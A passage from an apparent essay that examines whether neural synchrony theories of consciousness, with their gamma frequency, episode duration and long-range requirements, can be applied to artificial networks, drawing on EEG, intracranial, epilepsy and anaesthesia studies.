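The results make it hard to draw a boundary around gamma. In one session, Roberts and colleagues recorded a rhythm of about 30 Hz in both areas for stripes at 16% contrast, which people can see easily. That is below the 35 Hz lower limit of Crick and Koch's wider range. *Multiple gamma rhythms carry distinct spatial frequency information in primary visual cortex* divides gamma into three rhythms, at roughly 25 to 40, 45 to 60 and 65 to 90 Hz, which respond to different features of an image and probably have different origins. A theory that requires "gamma" would then need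 to specify which of these rhythms it requires.

More recent modelling suggests that the frequency results from the circuit. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) describes a mathematical model of V1 and V2 in which coherence between the two areas peaks at higher frequencies as contrast rises, as it does in monkeys. The gamma peaks vanish without normalisation, a process that scales each neuron's response by the activity of the neurons around it.

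### Gamma from the eye muscles

Much of the human evidence came from electrodes on the scalp, which commonly pick up a burst of gamma activity 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. Many researchers took this burst as a sign that neurons were synchronising. In *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades*, Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues (2008) recorded the scalp signal while tracking people's eyes. On single trials, the burst coincided with the start of miniature saccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that each produce an electrical spike. The eyes make fewer of these movements just after a picture appears and then more of them, which accounts for the timing of the burst.

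*Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG* (Hipp and Siegel, 2013) showed that the spike can easily be mistaken for brain activity. The subjects made about 1.2 of these eye movements a second. When the analysis was restricted to sources inside the brain, the resulting gamma activity appeared to come from the part of the frontal lobe nearest the eye muscles. A single muscle can also affect several electrodes at once, which could look like long-range synchrony.

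Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues accepted that neurons produce gamma rhythms, which other methods had shown conclusively. Their finding concerns the brief, broad burst recorded on the scalp. Theorists including Singer contested it in a published response (Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues, 2009), and Yuval-Greenberg, Keren and colleagues (2009) replied in the same issue. Yuval-Greenberg's objection applies much less to the beta synchrony in Gaillard's patients, because the electrodes were inside the brain and each signal was the difference between two neighbouring contacts.

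*Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) combines recordings from the scalp and from inside the brain. Beta and gamma activity just before a target appeared differed between seen and missed targets. At an electrode on the left of the forehead, it was higher before missed ones. These differences are in the strength of the activity, not its synchrony, but they are a reason not to treat more beta or gamma as a sign of consciousness.

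### What a frequency requirement could mean for a machine

Suppose a theorist nevertheless keeps gamma as a requirement and wants to apply it to a machine. There are at least three precise ways to fill in what the theory leaves open.

The absolute reading takes the published figures literally, so the machine must complete a certain number of cycles per second, such as 30 to 100. This would also make sense if consciousness depended on a physical effect that is sensitive to the real rate, as many effects of electromagnetic fields are. Closer to Truth lists Singer and Melloni's theory under electromagnetic field theories, although its summary of the theory doesn't mention fields. The main difficulty is that brain synchrony isn't confined to a narrow band, as the stripes and the visible words show. The same frequency also doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. According to *The gamma rhythm as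 a guardian of brain health* (2024), the cortex can generate visual gamma by itself in macaques, while in mice the retina and the thalamus are involved. A band wide enough to cover the brain's frequencies would also include much else, such as the generators of an electricity grid, which turn in synchrony over thousands of kilometres at 50 or 60 Hz.

The relative reading compares the length of a cycle with the system's time constants, which are the times its parts take to respond and to affect one another. The reason for this reading is that these time constants may explain why the brain has rhythms in the gamma range. In the standard account, excitatory neurons fire and drive nearby inhibitory neurons, which fire a few milliseconds later and silence them. The inhibition takes about 10 milliseconds to wear off, and the excitatory neurons' membranes, whose time constants are often 10 to 20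 milliseconds, then have to charge up again before the cells can fire. One round takes roughly 25 milliseconds, which gives a frequency of 40 Hz. The same loop would run faster if the membranes and synapses were faster.

Discover's *Gamma Waves* gives the simpler explanation that 40 Hz is probably just the maximum rate at which neurons can fire, a limit silicon chips don't share. That can't be quite right, because many neurons can fire faster and some gamma rhythms reach 90 Hz. But on either explanation, 40 Hz reflects what the brain is made of. A theorist who accepts this has little reason to require it of a system made of something else.

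On the phase-only reading, units only have to keep a stable phase relation, at any frequency. This fits Crick and Koch's emphasis on correlated firing. It also fits Kuramoto's equation, in which the condition for locking involves the difference between two natural frequencies but not how high they are. *Tuning Neural Synchronization* (2022) reports that the same kind of rule describes how flickering lights entrain the brain's alpha rhythm, at 8 to 12 Hz, so the rule isn't specific to gamma.

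Two changes to the oscillators distinguish these readings. If every rate in the system, including the strength of the pull, becomes 1,000 times greater, the frequencies in hertz change, but their ratios to the system's time constants and the phase relations do not. The answer can therefore change only under the absolute reading. If 1,000 Hz is instead added to each natural frequency and everything else stays the same, oscillators that ran at 36 and 32 Hz now run at 1,036 and 1,032 Hz. The difference is still 4 Hz, so in the equation they affect each other exactly as before, but each cycle is now very short compared with the system's other time constants. In this case the answer can change under both the absolute and relative readings, but not under the phase-only reading.

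Real neurons would not tolerate the second change so well, because signals between them take time to arrive, and a delay that is a small part of a cycle at 36 Hz is many cycles at 1,036 Hz. This is the best argument for the relative reading over the phase-only one, at least if the theory depends on how neurons communicate and not just on the pattern of their phases.

### One computation at several speeds

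An artificial oscillator might complete a cycle every 8 updates. If each update takes 3.125 milliseconds, a cycle takes 25 milliseconds and the oscillator runs at 40 Hz. If a faster processor does each update in 0.5 milliseconds, a cycle takes 4 milliseconds and the frequency is 250 Hz. On both processors, the program goes through the same numbers in the same order and gives the same output.

On the absolute reading, with a band of 30 to 100 Hz, an update has to take between 1.25 and about 4.2 milliseconds. Only the slower machine qualifies. But the programmer could bring the faster machine into the band by making it wait 2.625 milliseconds after every update. The absolute reading therefore implies that idle time can determine whether a machine meets a condition for consciousness.

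Synchrony theories also need to specify whether frequencies in a brain simulation are measured in simulated time or physical time. Suppose a rhythm runs at 40 Hz in simulated time, but the computer needs ten seconds to simulate one second. In physical time the rhythm runs at 4 Hz, which puts it in the theta band instead of the gamma band. Physical time seems the natural choice on the absolute reading, but the verdict on a simulation would then depend on how fast the computer runs it.

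The problem extends beyond ordinary digital programs. BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, models neurons with small analogue circuits whose voltages rise and fall like the voltage across a cell's membrane. Its current version runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds becomes 10 microseconds, and a modelled rhythm of 40 Hz runs at 40 kHz on the chip. To produce a physical rhythm of 40 Hz, a user would have to model one with a cycle every 25 seconds, far slower than any rhythm in the theories.

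In the table, "passes" means only that frequency does not rule the system out. The last column assumes that the units hold a stable phase relation. The bottom row is for networks such as KomplexNet, whose phases settle at fixed values.

| System | Real frequency | Absolute reading (30–100 Hz) | Relative reading | Phase-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates per cycle, 3.125 ms each | 40 Hz | Passes | Depends on the ratio required | Passes |
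| 8 updates per cycle, 0.5 ms each | 250 Hz | Fails | Same answer as at 40 Hz | Passes |
| 40 Hz rhythm modelled on BrainScaleS | 40 kHz | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Phases at rest | 0 Hz | Fails | Fails | Passes |

BrainScaleS qualifies under the relative reading because all its modelled time constants shrink in the same proportion, which preserves the ratio in the modelled brain tissue. The 8-update oscillator does not model a brain, so someone has to specify the ratio.

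Gaillard and colleagues associate gamma cycles of 10 to 30 milliseconds in the brain with signal delays of 1 to 3 milliseconds, and beta cycles of 30 to 80 milliseconds with delays of 5 to 15. If the shorter cycles go with the shorter delays, a cycle is about 10 times as long as the delay in gamma and 5 or 6 times as long in beta. In the artificial oscillator, if a signal takes one update to pass from one unit to another, a cycle is 8 times as long as the delay, whatever the processor speed. By this rough comparison, the oscillator is within the range for brains. But delay is only one of the time constants involved. Comparing the cycle with the time constant of the membrane or of inhibition would give different ratios, and none of the five theories specifies which to use.

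## How long and how strongly units must stay synchronised

Counting in cycles avoids some of the trouble with clock speed, but a theory still has to specify how many cycles the units must stay synchronised for, and how closely. Of the five theories, only Crick and Koch's includes a duration in milliseconds. That duration, 50 to 250 milliseconds (2 to 10 cycles at 40 Hz), is how long it takes to become conscious of something, not how long the neurons must then stay synchronised.

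Discussions of timing often confuse three quantities. Time to onset is the delay between a stimulus and the start of synchrony. Episode length is how long the units then hold their phase relation. The length of a felt moment is how long the resulting experience lasts for the person having it. Synchrony could begin 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, last 60 milliseconds and start an experience that lasts a second, and none of these values determines the others.

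### Onsets, episodes and felt moments

Crick and Koch mentioned that attention may move to a new place about every 60 milliseconds, which would leave time for only two or three cycles per object at 40 Hz. Synchrony might not have to last for as long as the object stays in working memory. Neurons in a monkey's temporal cortex can keep firing for 10 to 20 seconds after a stimulus, and Crick and Koch thought this firing might not need to oscillate, since people can remember a task without being vividly conscious of it all the time.

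The best-known measurement of an episode is from 1999. Eugenio Rodriguez, Francisco Varela and four colleagues showed ten people black-and-white images that look like a face when upright and like meaningless patches when upside down. The subjects pressed one of two keys to report whether they had seen a face. *Synchrony and "Perception's Shadow"* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, gives the timings. When people saw a face, synchrony between distant scalp electrodes rose between 200 and 260 milliseconds after the image appeared. Gamma activity around then peaked at about 36 Hz, so the episode lasted roughly two cycles. Synchrony fell sharply at about 500 milliseconds. It returned at around 700 milliseconds whether or not the person had seen a face, which Rodriguez and colleagues attributed to the key press. They concluded that the brain has to undo one synchronous assembly before it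 can form the next.

Only 7% of the synchronous pairs were neighbouring electrodes, so single sources spreading through the scalp are unlikely to explain the result. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Scalp voltages are measured against a reference electrode, and activity at a shared reference can make distant sites look synchronous. The 200 to 260 millisecond window also falls within the burst that Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues traced to eye muscles. Other researchers, who later used upright, inverted and scrambled images of the same type, found synchrony even when people saw no face, and the difference between conditions disappeared once they optimised their recording and analysis settings. The 60 millisecond figure is therefore weak evidence. The rise and fall does have some independent support from magnetic recordings of people looking for two targets in quick succession. When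 people caught both, beta synchrony rose for each target and dropped further in between.

In 2007 Melloni, Singer and others asked people whether two successive words were the same, and masked the first so that it was readable on only some trials. For readable words, gamma synchrony between distant electrodes rose within about 180 milliseconds. By about 300 milliseconds the synchrony had become local, although people still had to keep the word in mind. While they did so, theta rhythms at the front of the head grew stronger. These results are the main basis for Singer and Melloni's view that gamma synchrony updates the content of experience and theta maintains it.

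If people went on experiencing the word after 300 milliseconds, long-distance gamma synchrony can start an experience but isn't needed to continue it. Perhaps theta takes over, but the experimenters measured stronger theta rhythms at the front of the head, which is not the same as theta synchrony between distant areas. People presumably also saw the fixation cross, masks and blank screen in each trial, yet only the readable words produced the burst.

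Gaillard and colleagues found their beta synchrony later, between 300 and 500 milliseconds, which is four cycles at 20 Hz. Singer suggests that their electrodes may have missed an earlier burst because they covered only parts of the brain. A delay measured from the stimulus also includes the time the person takes to make sense of it. *To Perceive or Not Perceive* reports that people took varying times to discover the object in ambiguous images, and that the timing of the increase in gamma activity depended on when they perceived it.

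*Rhythms of Consciousness* (Doesburg, Green and colleagues, 2009) makes the most explicit proposal about how long a felt moment lasts. Doesburg and colleagues showed a different image to each eye, which makes people see one image for a while and then the other. The nine people whose recordings they analysed pressed a button at each switch. Gamma activity was high 540 to 600 milliseconds before the press, low around 400, and high again 220 to 280 milliseconds before it. Allowing for reaction time, the later burst roughly coincides with the switch. They propose that each burst is a discrete moment of experience, that theta rhythms pace the bursts, and that a person can therefore have only one new experience per theta cycle. They define theta as 4 to 7 Hz, so a cycle lasts 143 to 250 milliseconds. As support, they note that people often miss a second target that appears 180 to 500 milliseconds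 after the first, and do worst at about 225.

The bursts they report don't fit this band very well. Even the nearest edges of the two windows are 260 milliseconds apart, so there are fewer than four bursts a second. Each image stayed visible for 782 milliseconds on average, long enough for at least two bursts. So either the person has several brief experiences of the same image and doesn't notice the gaps, or one experience outlasts the synchrony that started it.

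Singer's writings imply an upper limit on how long an episode of synchrony can last. People shift their gaze about four times a second when they look around, and what they are aware of can change just as fast, so the assemblies have to re-form within about 250 milliseconds.

| Source | Time to onset | Length of episode | Length of a felt moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch | 50–250 ms to become conscious | | |
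| Rodriguez and colleagues | About 200 ms | About 60 ms | |
| Melloni's masked words | Within about 180 ms | Local by about 300 ms | |
| Gaillard and colleagues | About 300 ms | Up to about 200 ms | |
| Doesburg and colleagues | | Under one theta cycle | One theta cycle, 143–250 ms |
| Singer | | Up to about 250 ms when content keeps changing | |

### Why a few cycles are hard to tell from chance

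Two units with unrelated phases still get a phase-locking value above 0 over a short period, because a handful of random arrows rarely cancel out. Suppose there are n independent phase differences, each an arrow of length 1 in a random direction. The squared length of their sum is n on average: each arrow contributes 1, and the terms for pairs of different arrows average out to 0. Dividing the sum by n gives the average arrow, whose typical length is therefore about 1/√n. The mean length is slightly lower:

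expected value by chance ≈ (√π / 2) / √n ≈ 0.886 / √n

Random phases give an average phase-locking value of about 0.44 for 4 phase differences, 0.28 for 10 and 0.09 for 100. If each cycle supplies one independent phase difference, Crick and Koch's 250 milliseconds supply 10 at 40 Hz. Random phases would then exceed 0.54 about one time in 20. Sampling the voltage a thousand times a second doesn't help much, because successive samples within a cycle give nearly the same phase difference.

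Very regular oscillators cause a different problem. Suppose one runs at 40 Hz and another at 38 Hz, with no connection between them. Over 50 milliseconds they drift apart by a tenth of a cycle, and their phase-locking value is 0.98. The value falls to 0.64 over 250 milliseconds, when they drift by half a cycle, and to 0 over 500 milliseconds, when they drift by a full cycle. A theory that required a value of at least 0.6 without fixing the duration would count this pair as synchronous or not depending on how long the measurement lasted.

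Experimenters compensate for the small number of cycles by repeating the stimulus. With 100 trials, they can compare the phase differences at the same moment in each trial, and the chance level falls to 0.09. But this tests whether the same phase difference recurs from trial to trial. If two areas lock firmly at 90° on one trial and at 200° on the next, a value calculated across trials can be near 0 even though the areas were synchronous every time. The theories are about what happens within a single trial, when a person has the experience.

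Synchrony theories need a threshold because synchrony comes in degrees. Any two active neurons have some phase-locking value over any short period, so without a minimum strength and duration, nearly everything in the brain would count as synchronised. None of the five theories gives either minimum. Singer proposes that conscious processing differs from unconscious processing in the spatial scale, precision and stability of synchrony, but gives no numbers for them.

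The experiments don't supply the numbers either. They need only show a difference between seen and unseen stimuli, and the values themselves depend on the method. For example, a 10 Hz-wide filter leaves only two or three independent phase differences in 250 milliseconds of noise, which raises the chance level to between 0.5 and 0.6. Lowet and colleagues described pairs of V1 sites with values from 0.11 to 0.51, so even a moderate threshold could exclude neurons in the same visual area that were responding to the same pattern.

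A theorist could avoid setting a threshold by treating consciousness, like synchrony, as a matter of degree. Singer expects the conscious state to fade gradually from alertness to sleep. But the simplest version, in which more synchrony means more consciousness, conflicts with the evidence from epilepsy and anaesthesia.

### Too much synchrony

Seizures that begin in the temporal lobe impair consciousness in 60 to 80% of patients, according to *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (2022). In *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures* (2009), Arthuis, Bartolomei and colleagues studied 12 patients who had electrodes deep in the brain to plan surgery. They measured synchrony over time by calculating how well the signal from one region predicted the signal from a distant one, allowing for nonlinear relationships. In seizures with loss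 of consciousness, synchrony increased between distant structures, including the thalamus and the parietal cortex. The more synchrony there was between thalamus and cortex, the deeper the loss. Arthuis and colleagues suggest that excessive synchrony overloads these structures, so that they can't process incoming information.

A competing explanation is that the seizure shuts down the systems that keep the cortex awake. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* (2024) notes that patients who lose consciousness have fast seizure activity in the temporal lobe but slow waves of 1 to 2 Hz in the frontal and parietal cortex, much as in deep sleep. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* (2025) proposes that the seizure both inhibits the arousal systems directly and removes some of the excitation they normally receive. Slow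 waves that spread over several regions could by themselves make distant signals more similar, so the synchrony may be a by-product of these waves. Even then, patients would have strong long-distance synchrony without consciousness, so such synchrony isn't sufficient for consciousness.

Anaesthesia gives a similar result in undamaged brains. In *Cortical hypersynchrony predicts breakdown of sensory processing during loss of consciousness* (2011), Supp, Siegel and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the anaesthetic propofol in steps while recording from the scalp. They also stimulated a nerve at the wrist to see how far the signal got. As the volunteers lost consciousness, a strongly synchronous rhythm of 8 to 14 Hz appeared across the frontal cortex. The first cortical response to the wrist stimulus survived, but the later response weakened. Supp's conference summary, *Symposium 1 Talk 1*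 (2012), described a state in which the brain processes information poorly and its areas are much less integrated.

Other researchers have measured this synchrony using coherence, which runs from 0 to 1 like the phase-locking value but gives more weight to strong oscillations. The frontal rhythm had a coherence of 0.9 at about 11 Hz in eight volunteers under propofol, and 0.8 at about 13 Hz in nine under the sedative dexmedetomidine. Different scalp electrodes can pick up the same source, so these values probably overstate the synchrony between separate groups of neurons.

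Anaesthesia doesn't increase every kind of synchrony, however. Trafton's *Inside the unconscious brain* describes recordings from patients losing consciousness under a common anaesthetic. Very slow oscillations appeared, out of step between regions, and each region had short bursts of activity separated by longer silences. Laura Lewis, one of the researchers, told MIT News that activity in a small area can look fairly normal, but the silences interrupt it every few hundred milliseconds and prevent communication. So an anaesthetised brain can have too much synchrony in one frequency band and too little in another.

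Singer's reply to the evidence of excess synchrony is that the waking brain as a whole is desynchronised, and that it forms limited synchronous groups against this background and soon dissolves them. Ten groups of neurons with independent phases take ten numbers to describe and can be sorted into assemblies in many ways, but if all ten are locked at the same phase, one number describes them and they can't be sorted into separate assemblies. On this view, widespread synchrony abolishes consciousness for much the same reason that an order parameter of 1 would merge the red and green balls.

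The reply is plausible, and it fits the slow waves that sweep across large parts of the cortex in deep sleep. But it means that synchrony needs a maximum as well as a minimum. Without a value for either, a theorist can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that an unconscious person had too little synchrony or too much. It is also unclear whether the maximum applies to how far synchrony spreads or how long it lasts, because seizures and propofol produce synchrony that is both widespread and long-lasting. The experiments therefore can't show whether a small group of neurons that stayed in step for a minute would exceed the maximum if the rest were desynchronised.

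### Networks that settle and stop

Some artificial networks produce this combination of limited groups and lasting synchrony. In a successful run of KomplexNet, the groups for the two digits settle at opposite phases and stay there. These phases cancel, so overall synchrony is low, as Singer's reply requires, but synchrony within each group is nearly perfect and has no natural end.

One could treat constant phase differences as a single, very long episode of synchrony. Because the differences never change, the phase-locking value is 1 over any number of updates, and the network meets any minimum a theorist might set. But it's unclear when the episode ends. It might last as long as the program runs, in which case a programmer could prolong it by repeating an update that changes nothing. Or it might last as long as the phases remain in memory, even if the computer is no longer computing anything.

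Alternatively, there is no episode, because nothing oscillates, and a requirement of 2 to 10 cycles can't apply to phases that never complete one. But adding the same natural frequency to every unit would make all the phases rotate together forever without changing the differences between them, and so without changing how the features are grouped. Something similar happens in Miyato and colleagues' network, where successive patterns eventually differ only by a shared rotation. A theorist who excludes a network for lacking this rotation would have to explain why it matters to consciousness.

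A better reason for exclusion is that the relations between the units have stopped changing. Closer to Truth describes consciousness in Singer and Melloni's theory as an emergent property of "metastable brain dynamics". Metastable units are drawn towards a phase relation but don't settle into it. *Brain coordination dynamics* (Tognoli and Kelso, 2008) uses metastability to explain how brain areas can cooperate and still keep their separate functions.

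The equation for two Kuramoto oscillators shows how this can happen. Suppose the coupling is 1 in both directions and their natural frequencies differ by 2.1, just beyond the limit of 2 for locking. The gap between them then grows at a rate of

2.1 − 2 sin(gap)

The phase gap between the two oscillators grows at a rate of 0.1 when it is 90° and 4.1 when it is 270°. The faster oscillator therefore stays about a quarter of a cycle ahead for most of the time, then quickly gains a full cycle on the other and returns to the same lead. It spends 77% of the time within 45° of that lead. Over many repetitions the phase-locking value is 0.73, even though the oscillators never lock.

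If a theory requires relations that form and dissolve, a network at rest does not qualify, however well it has grouped the features. The period before it comes to rest might still count, since that is when the groups form. In KomplexNet this period would last at most 15 updates, and afterwards only a new image or the end of the program would dissolve the groups.

A network that settles into a stable grouping would still form and dissolve groups repeatedly if it were shown a stream of new images, and changing input probably has this effect in S²-Net. Whether that is enough depends on whether the changes have to arise within the system itself. In Doesburg's experiment the two images stayed the same, yet people's perception kept switching and bursts of gamma activity came and went. When KomplexNet is shown one unchanging image, it keeps the grouping it has found. A designer could probably make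 such a network keep regrouping by giving its units natural frequencies slightly too far apart to lock, but the theories don't specify how much regrouping is required.

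## How far apart and how many the synchronised units must be

Strong synchrony can occur in people who are unconscious during seizures or under propofol, so synchrony theories need some further condition. Singer and Melloni require the synchronised areas to be far apart and to do different jobs. Their main evidence is the masked-word experiment in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (Melloni, Molina and colleagues, 2007).

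### Seen and unseen words

Fifteen Spanish speakers saw a two-syllable noun for 33 milliseconds, with a patterned mask before and after it. A second word appeared 533 milliseconds later, and the participants judged whether the two words were the same. The experimenters made the first word visible or invisible by changing only the brightness of the masks. Participants got 94.5% right when the word was visible and 52.2%, no better than chance, when it wasn't. The experimenters subtracted the brain's response to the masks in the same way as Gaillard and colleagues.

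The brain still processed some of the meaning of the invisible words. In a separate test, 20 people sorted visible words into natural and man-made things. They answered 15 milliseconds faster when a hidden word shown just beforehand came from the same category.

Melloni and colleagues used 64 scalp electrodes to compare synchrony within and between patches of cortex. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of a large patch, and the rhythms of single neurons add up to a strong signal only if many of them are roughly in step, so the strength of gamma at one electrode is a rough sign of local synchrony. Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word, gamma strength at 50 to 57 Hz did not differ significantly between seen and unseen words. To measure synchrony between sites, the experimenters calculated a phase-locking value across trials for each of the 2,016 pairs of electrodes. In the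 same interval, the average over all pairs was higher for seen words. Seen words linked many sites at the back, top and front of the head, within and across hemispheres, while unseen words linked only a few.

A single source reaching several electrodes is unlikely to explain the result, because it would produce phase differences near zero and its effect would weaken with distance. In this experiment, the phase differences were widely scattered, and synchrony was more common between distant electrodes than between close ones. A stronger source, in the brain or in the eye muscles, should also have raised gamma strength.

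The difference in average synchrony only just reached significance (p = 0.044), so the result is not very robust. It also doesn't establish a minimum distance, because the average covered every pair of electrodes, including neighbours. The experiment therefore mainly compares synchrony between electrodes with activity under one electrode.

Other experiments mostly agree about distance, if not about frequency. Gaillard and colleagues found that beta synchrony rose for visible words while beta activity weakened. According to *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* (2012), visible and invisible faces produce similar face-specific responses in the visual cortex, but only visible faces change the synchronisation of oscillations and strengthen the links between higher and lower visual areas. Those areas are all in the visual system, so "long-range" synchrony may not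 need to reach the front of the brain. The evidence in *To Perceive or Not Perceive* is less clear, because both gamma activity and synchrony increased when people recognised an object.

### Does local gamma track awareness?

If local gamma also rises when people see something, it may be enough for awareness, with long-distance synchrony coming afterwards. Fisch and colleagues argued in 2009 that local gamma in the visual cortex reflects conscious perception. But a clearer stimulus both strengthens early, unconscious processing and makes people more likely to see it. Local gamma could therefore reflect only the unconscious processing and still correlate with seeing.

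Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012) separated these possibilities in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect...*. Six people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, saw noisy pictures for 150 milliseconds and reported whether they had seen a person in them. The experimenters made the person easier to see either by reducing the noise or by showing the patients a clear version of the picture in advance. Both methods increased "seen" reports by similar amounts, so both should also have increased local gamma if it reflected awareness.

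Seven electrodes, in five of the patients, responded specifically to pictures with people. At five of the seven, gamma was stronger when the patient reported seeing the person, as Fisch and colleagues would expect. Less noise increased gamma at six of the seven. Seeing the picture in advance did not increase gamma at any of them, although the test had about a 90% chance of detecting a 30% change.

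A patient who recognised the background could have inferred that the person was there, because every picture the patients studied in advance contained a person. Trials with only a background don't rule this out, because those backgrounds were new. In a follow-up, eight other people used an 11-point scale to rate how clearly they perceived the person. The result was much the same, which makes inference a less likely explanation.

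The experiment weakens the case for local gamma but does not directly support long-range synchrony, because the electrodes covered too little of the brain to measure it. Singer and Melloni, who favour the long-range view, co-wrote the paper. The experiment did not test their theory's prediction that seeing a picture in advance increases synchrony between distant areas.

### Long-range synchrony under anaesthesia

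Some evidence from anaesthesia fits the long-range view. In *Brain marker signals when anaesthesia takes hold*, Drew (2026) describes recordings from people about to have surgery, which showed that interaction between several brain areas faltered as the anaesthetic took effect.

Work from Earl Miller's group at MIT is harder to fit in. In 2025, according to the Picower Institute, Alexandra Bardon, Miller and colleagues gave two animals ketamine or dexmedetomidine, drugs that act on the brain in very different ways. With either drug, phase differences became more stable after the animals lost consciousness, especially at low frequencies. An upper and a lower region of the prefrontal cortex moved out of phase within each hemisphere, while phases became more aligned between the hemispheres than when the animals were awake.

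Whether these changes count as more synchrony or less depends on the definition. In the looser sense, which includes a stable lag, the unconscious animals had more synchrony. In the strict sense, they had less within each hemisphere and more between the two. If a theory requires "long-range synchrony" without specifying the sense or the pair of areas, the same recording could count as evidence for or against it.

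Waves that travel across the cortex may explain the pattern within a hemisphere. A wave reaches more distant places later, so the phase lag grows with distance. The lag shifted by 20° to 30° across 2.5 millimetres. At the same rate, it would be 160° to 240° across 20 millimetres, or about half a cycle. *Propofol-induced loss of responsiveness reorganizes cortical traveling waves in the human brain* reports that propofol also altered such waves in recordings from the temporal lobes of two people.

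The clearest counterexample to the claim that long-distance synchrony is sufficient for consciousness comes from mice. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that several anaesthetics synchronise one type of cortical neuron, and no other, across large distances. This synchrony was irregular rather than rhythmic, so it doesn't count against theories that require oscillation. It is harder to exclude under Crick and Koch's original theory, whose main requirement was correlated firing.

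### Distance without a cortex

"Long-range" can mean that the path between two units is long, that a signal between them has to cross many connections, that it takes a long time to arrive, or that the units belong to modules with different functions. In the cortex these properties tend to occur together, so neuroscientists seldom have to choose between them.

Even in the brain, physical distance doesn't perfectly match the number of connections between neurons. In *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness*, Singer explains that the cortex has a "small-world" architecture, in which any neuron can reach any other directly or through a few intermediate neurons. Two neurons at opposite ends of the brain may therefore be only a few connections apart. A minimum distance in centimetres is also hard to apply to other animals. A mouse's whole brain is little more than a centimetre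 long, so a minimum of 5 centimetres would mean that no mouse is conscious.

In a computer, the four measures are independent of one another. For example, each layer of the network that Miyato and colleagues used to find objects in images has 64 four-coordinate units at each patch of a 16-by-16 grid. At 4 bytes per coordinate, a layer fills 262,144 bytes.

Computer memory is one long row of numbered places, so a program has to store the grid in some order. Programs commonly store it feature by feature, starting with the first coordinate of unit 1 for all 256 patches, row by row, then the second coordinate of unit 1, and so on up to unit 64. In this order, units 1 and 64 of the same patch are 258,048 bytes apart, almost the full length of the layer. But unit 1 at the right end of the top row is only 4 bytes from unit 1 at the left end of the second row, although they represent opposite edges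 of the image.

Another common order keeps all the numbers for one patch together. The distances are then 1,008 bytes for the first pair and 1,024 for the second. Programmers choose between these orders for speed, and the network gives the same results either way, apart from rounding errors.

| Measure | Units 1 and 64 in the same patch | Unit 1 at opposite edges of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the image | None | 15 columns and 1 row |
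| Distance in memory, stored by feature | 258,048 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Distance in memory, stored by patch | 1,008 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Connections crossed | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | 1 update | 1 update |
| Job | Different features, same place | Same feature, different places |

The number of bytes between two units in memory is only a rough guide to the physical distance between them. A graphics processor spreads its memory over several chips and copies numbers to other parts of the hardware whenever it calculates with them, so units have no fixed location and no fixed distance from each other. If a theorist required a certain length of wire between units, an engineer could meet the requirement by splitting the network between two machines and connecting them with a long enough cable.

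Counting the connections between two units gives the same answer for every pair, because units in this network can influence one another across the whole image in a single update. Delay doesn't separate near pairs from far ones either. Fetching a number from distant memory takes longer, but the program waits until it has every number before it starts the next update. Both measures do distinguish near from far in networks where distant units can affect each other only through many connections or after many updates, as when units connect only to their neighbours.

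The remaining measure is function, which is also the closest to the original purpose of synchrony, because binding presupposes separate processing but not any particular distance. By this measure the two units in the same patch are further apart, because the network applies the same learned weights at every patch, so unit 1 responds to the same feature everywhere. However, nobody assigned the units their functions, so an experimenter would have to work out which features they respond to and decide how different two units' functions must be for them to belong to separate modules.

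S²-Net's 116 units stand for brain regions, some at opposite ends of the brain, but the numbers for all of them may fit in a few kilobytes of memory. Whether its synchrony is long-range depends on whether distance in the modelled brain counts, much as the frequency of a simulated rhythm depends on whether simulated time counts.

### The small network argument

A distance requirement leaves open how many units must take part. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) showed in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that if synchrony makes a system conscious, then three interconnected neurons that fire together are conscious. Hardly anyone believes that they are, so synchrony can't be sufficient for consciousness.

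The argument applies to many theories. If feedback between neurons is sufficient for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious, and if a closed loop of perception and action is sufficient, a thermostat is conscious too. Herzog and colleagues conclude that such properties may be necessary for consciousness, but that something must be added to them.

Having more neurons does not by itself make a network more capable of consciousness. In one thought experiment, 10 billion neurons form a line, each connected only to the neighbours on either side. Its proponents see no reason why this line should be more capable of consciousness than a line of three. Accidental synchrony is, however, less likely in a larger network. Random phases give an average order parameter of about 0.5 for three units, 0.08 for 116 and 0.007 for 16,384. This makes a measurement of synchrony more trustworthy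 in a large network, but it gives no reason to think that the network is conscious.

A theorist could instead require more complex connections. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness needs a cluster of neurons with strong internal connections, weak connections to the rest of the network and a large repertoire of states. Herzog and colleagues reply with a network of nine neurons in three groups of three. The connections between groups can be arbitrarily weak, which makes each group a distinct cluster. Each neuron's state consists of p bits, which gives the groups many states. The three neurons in a group settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. They therefore settle all p bits in under 200 milliseconds, however large p is.

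This reply is less convincing than the line of neurons, because the network is small only because each "neuron" does far more than a real one could. With ten bits, each has 1,024 possible states, and the last vote takes about 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a single spike. Still, a theorist who appeals to complexity has to specify which measure to use, what value is enough and why, and Herzog and colleagues found no theory that did.

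Adding attention matters more for synchrony theories, because Crick and Koch's theory and Prinz's theory already include it. Herzog and colleagues answer that attention can be one extra input from a second group of neurons, which might also be very small. They add that people can attend to things without being conscious of them. Prinz, who defines attention as making a representation available to working memory, could object that an extra input is not attention in this sense. But a working memory for one bit needs only a few neurons, so he would have to say how much working memory must hold.

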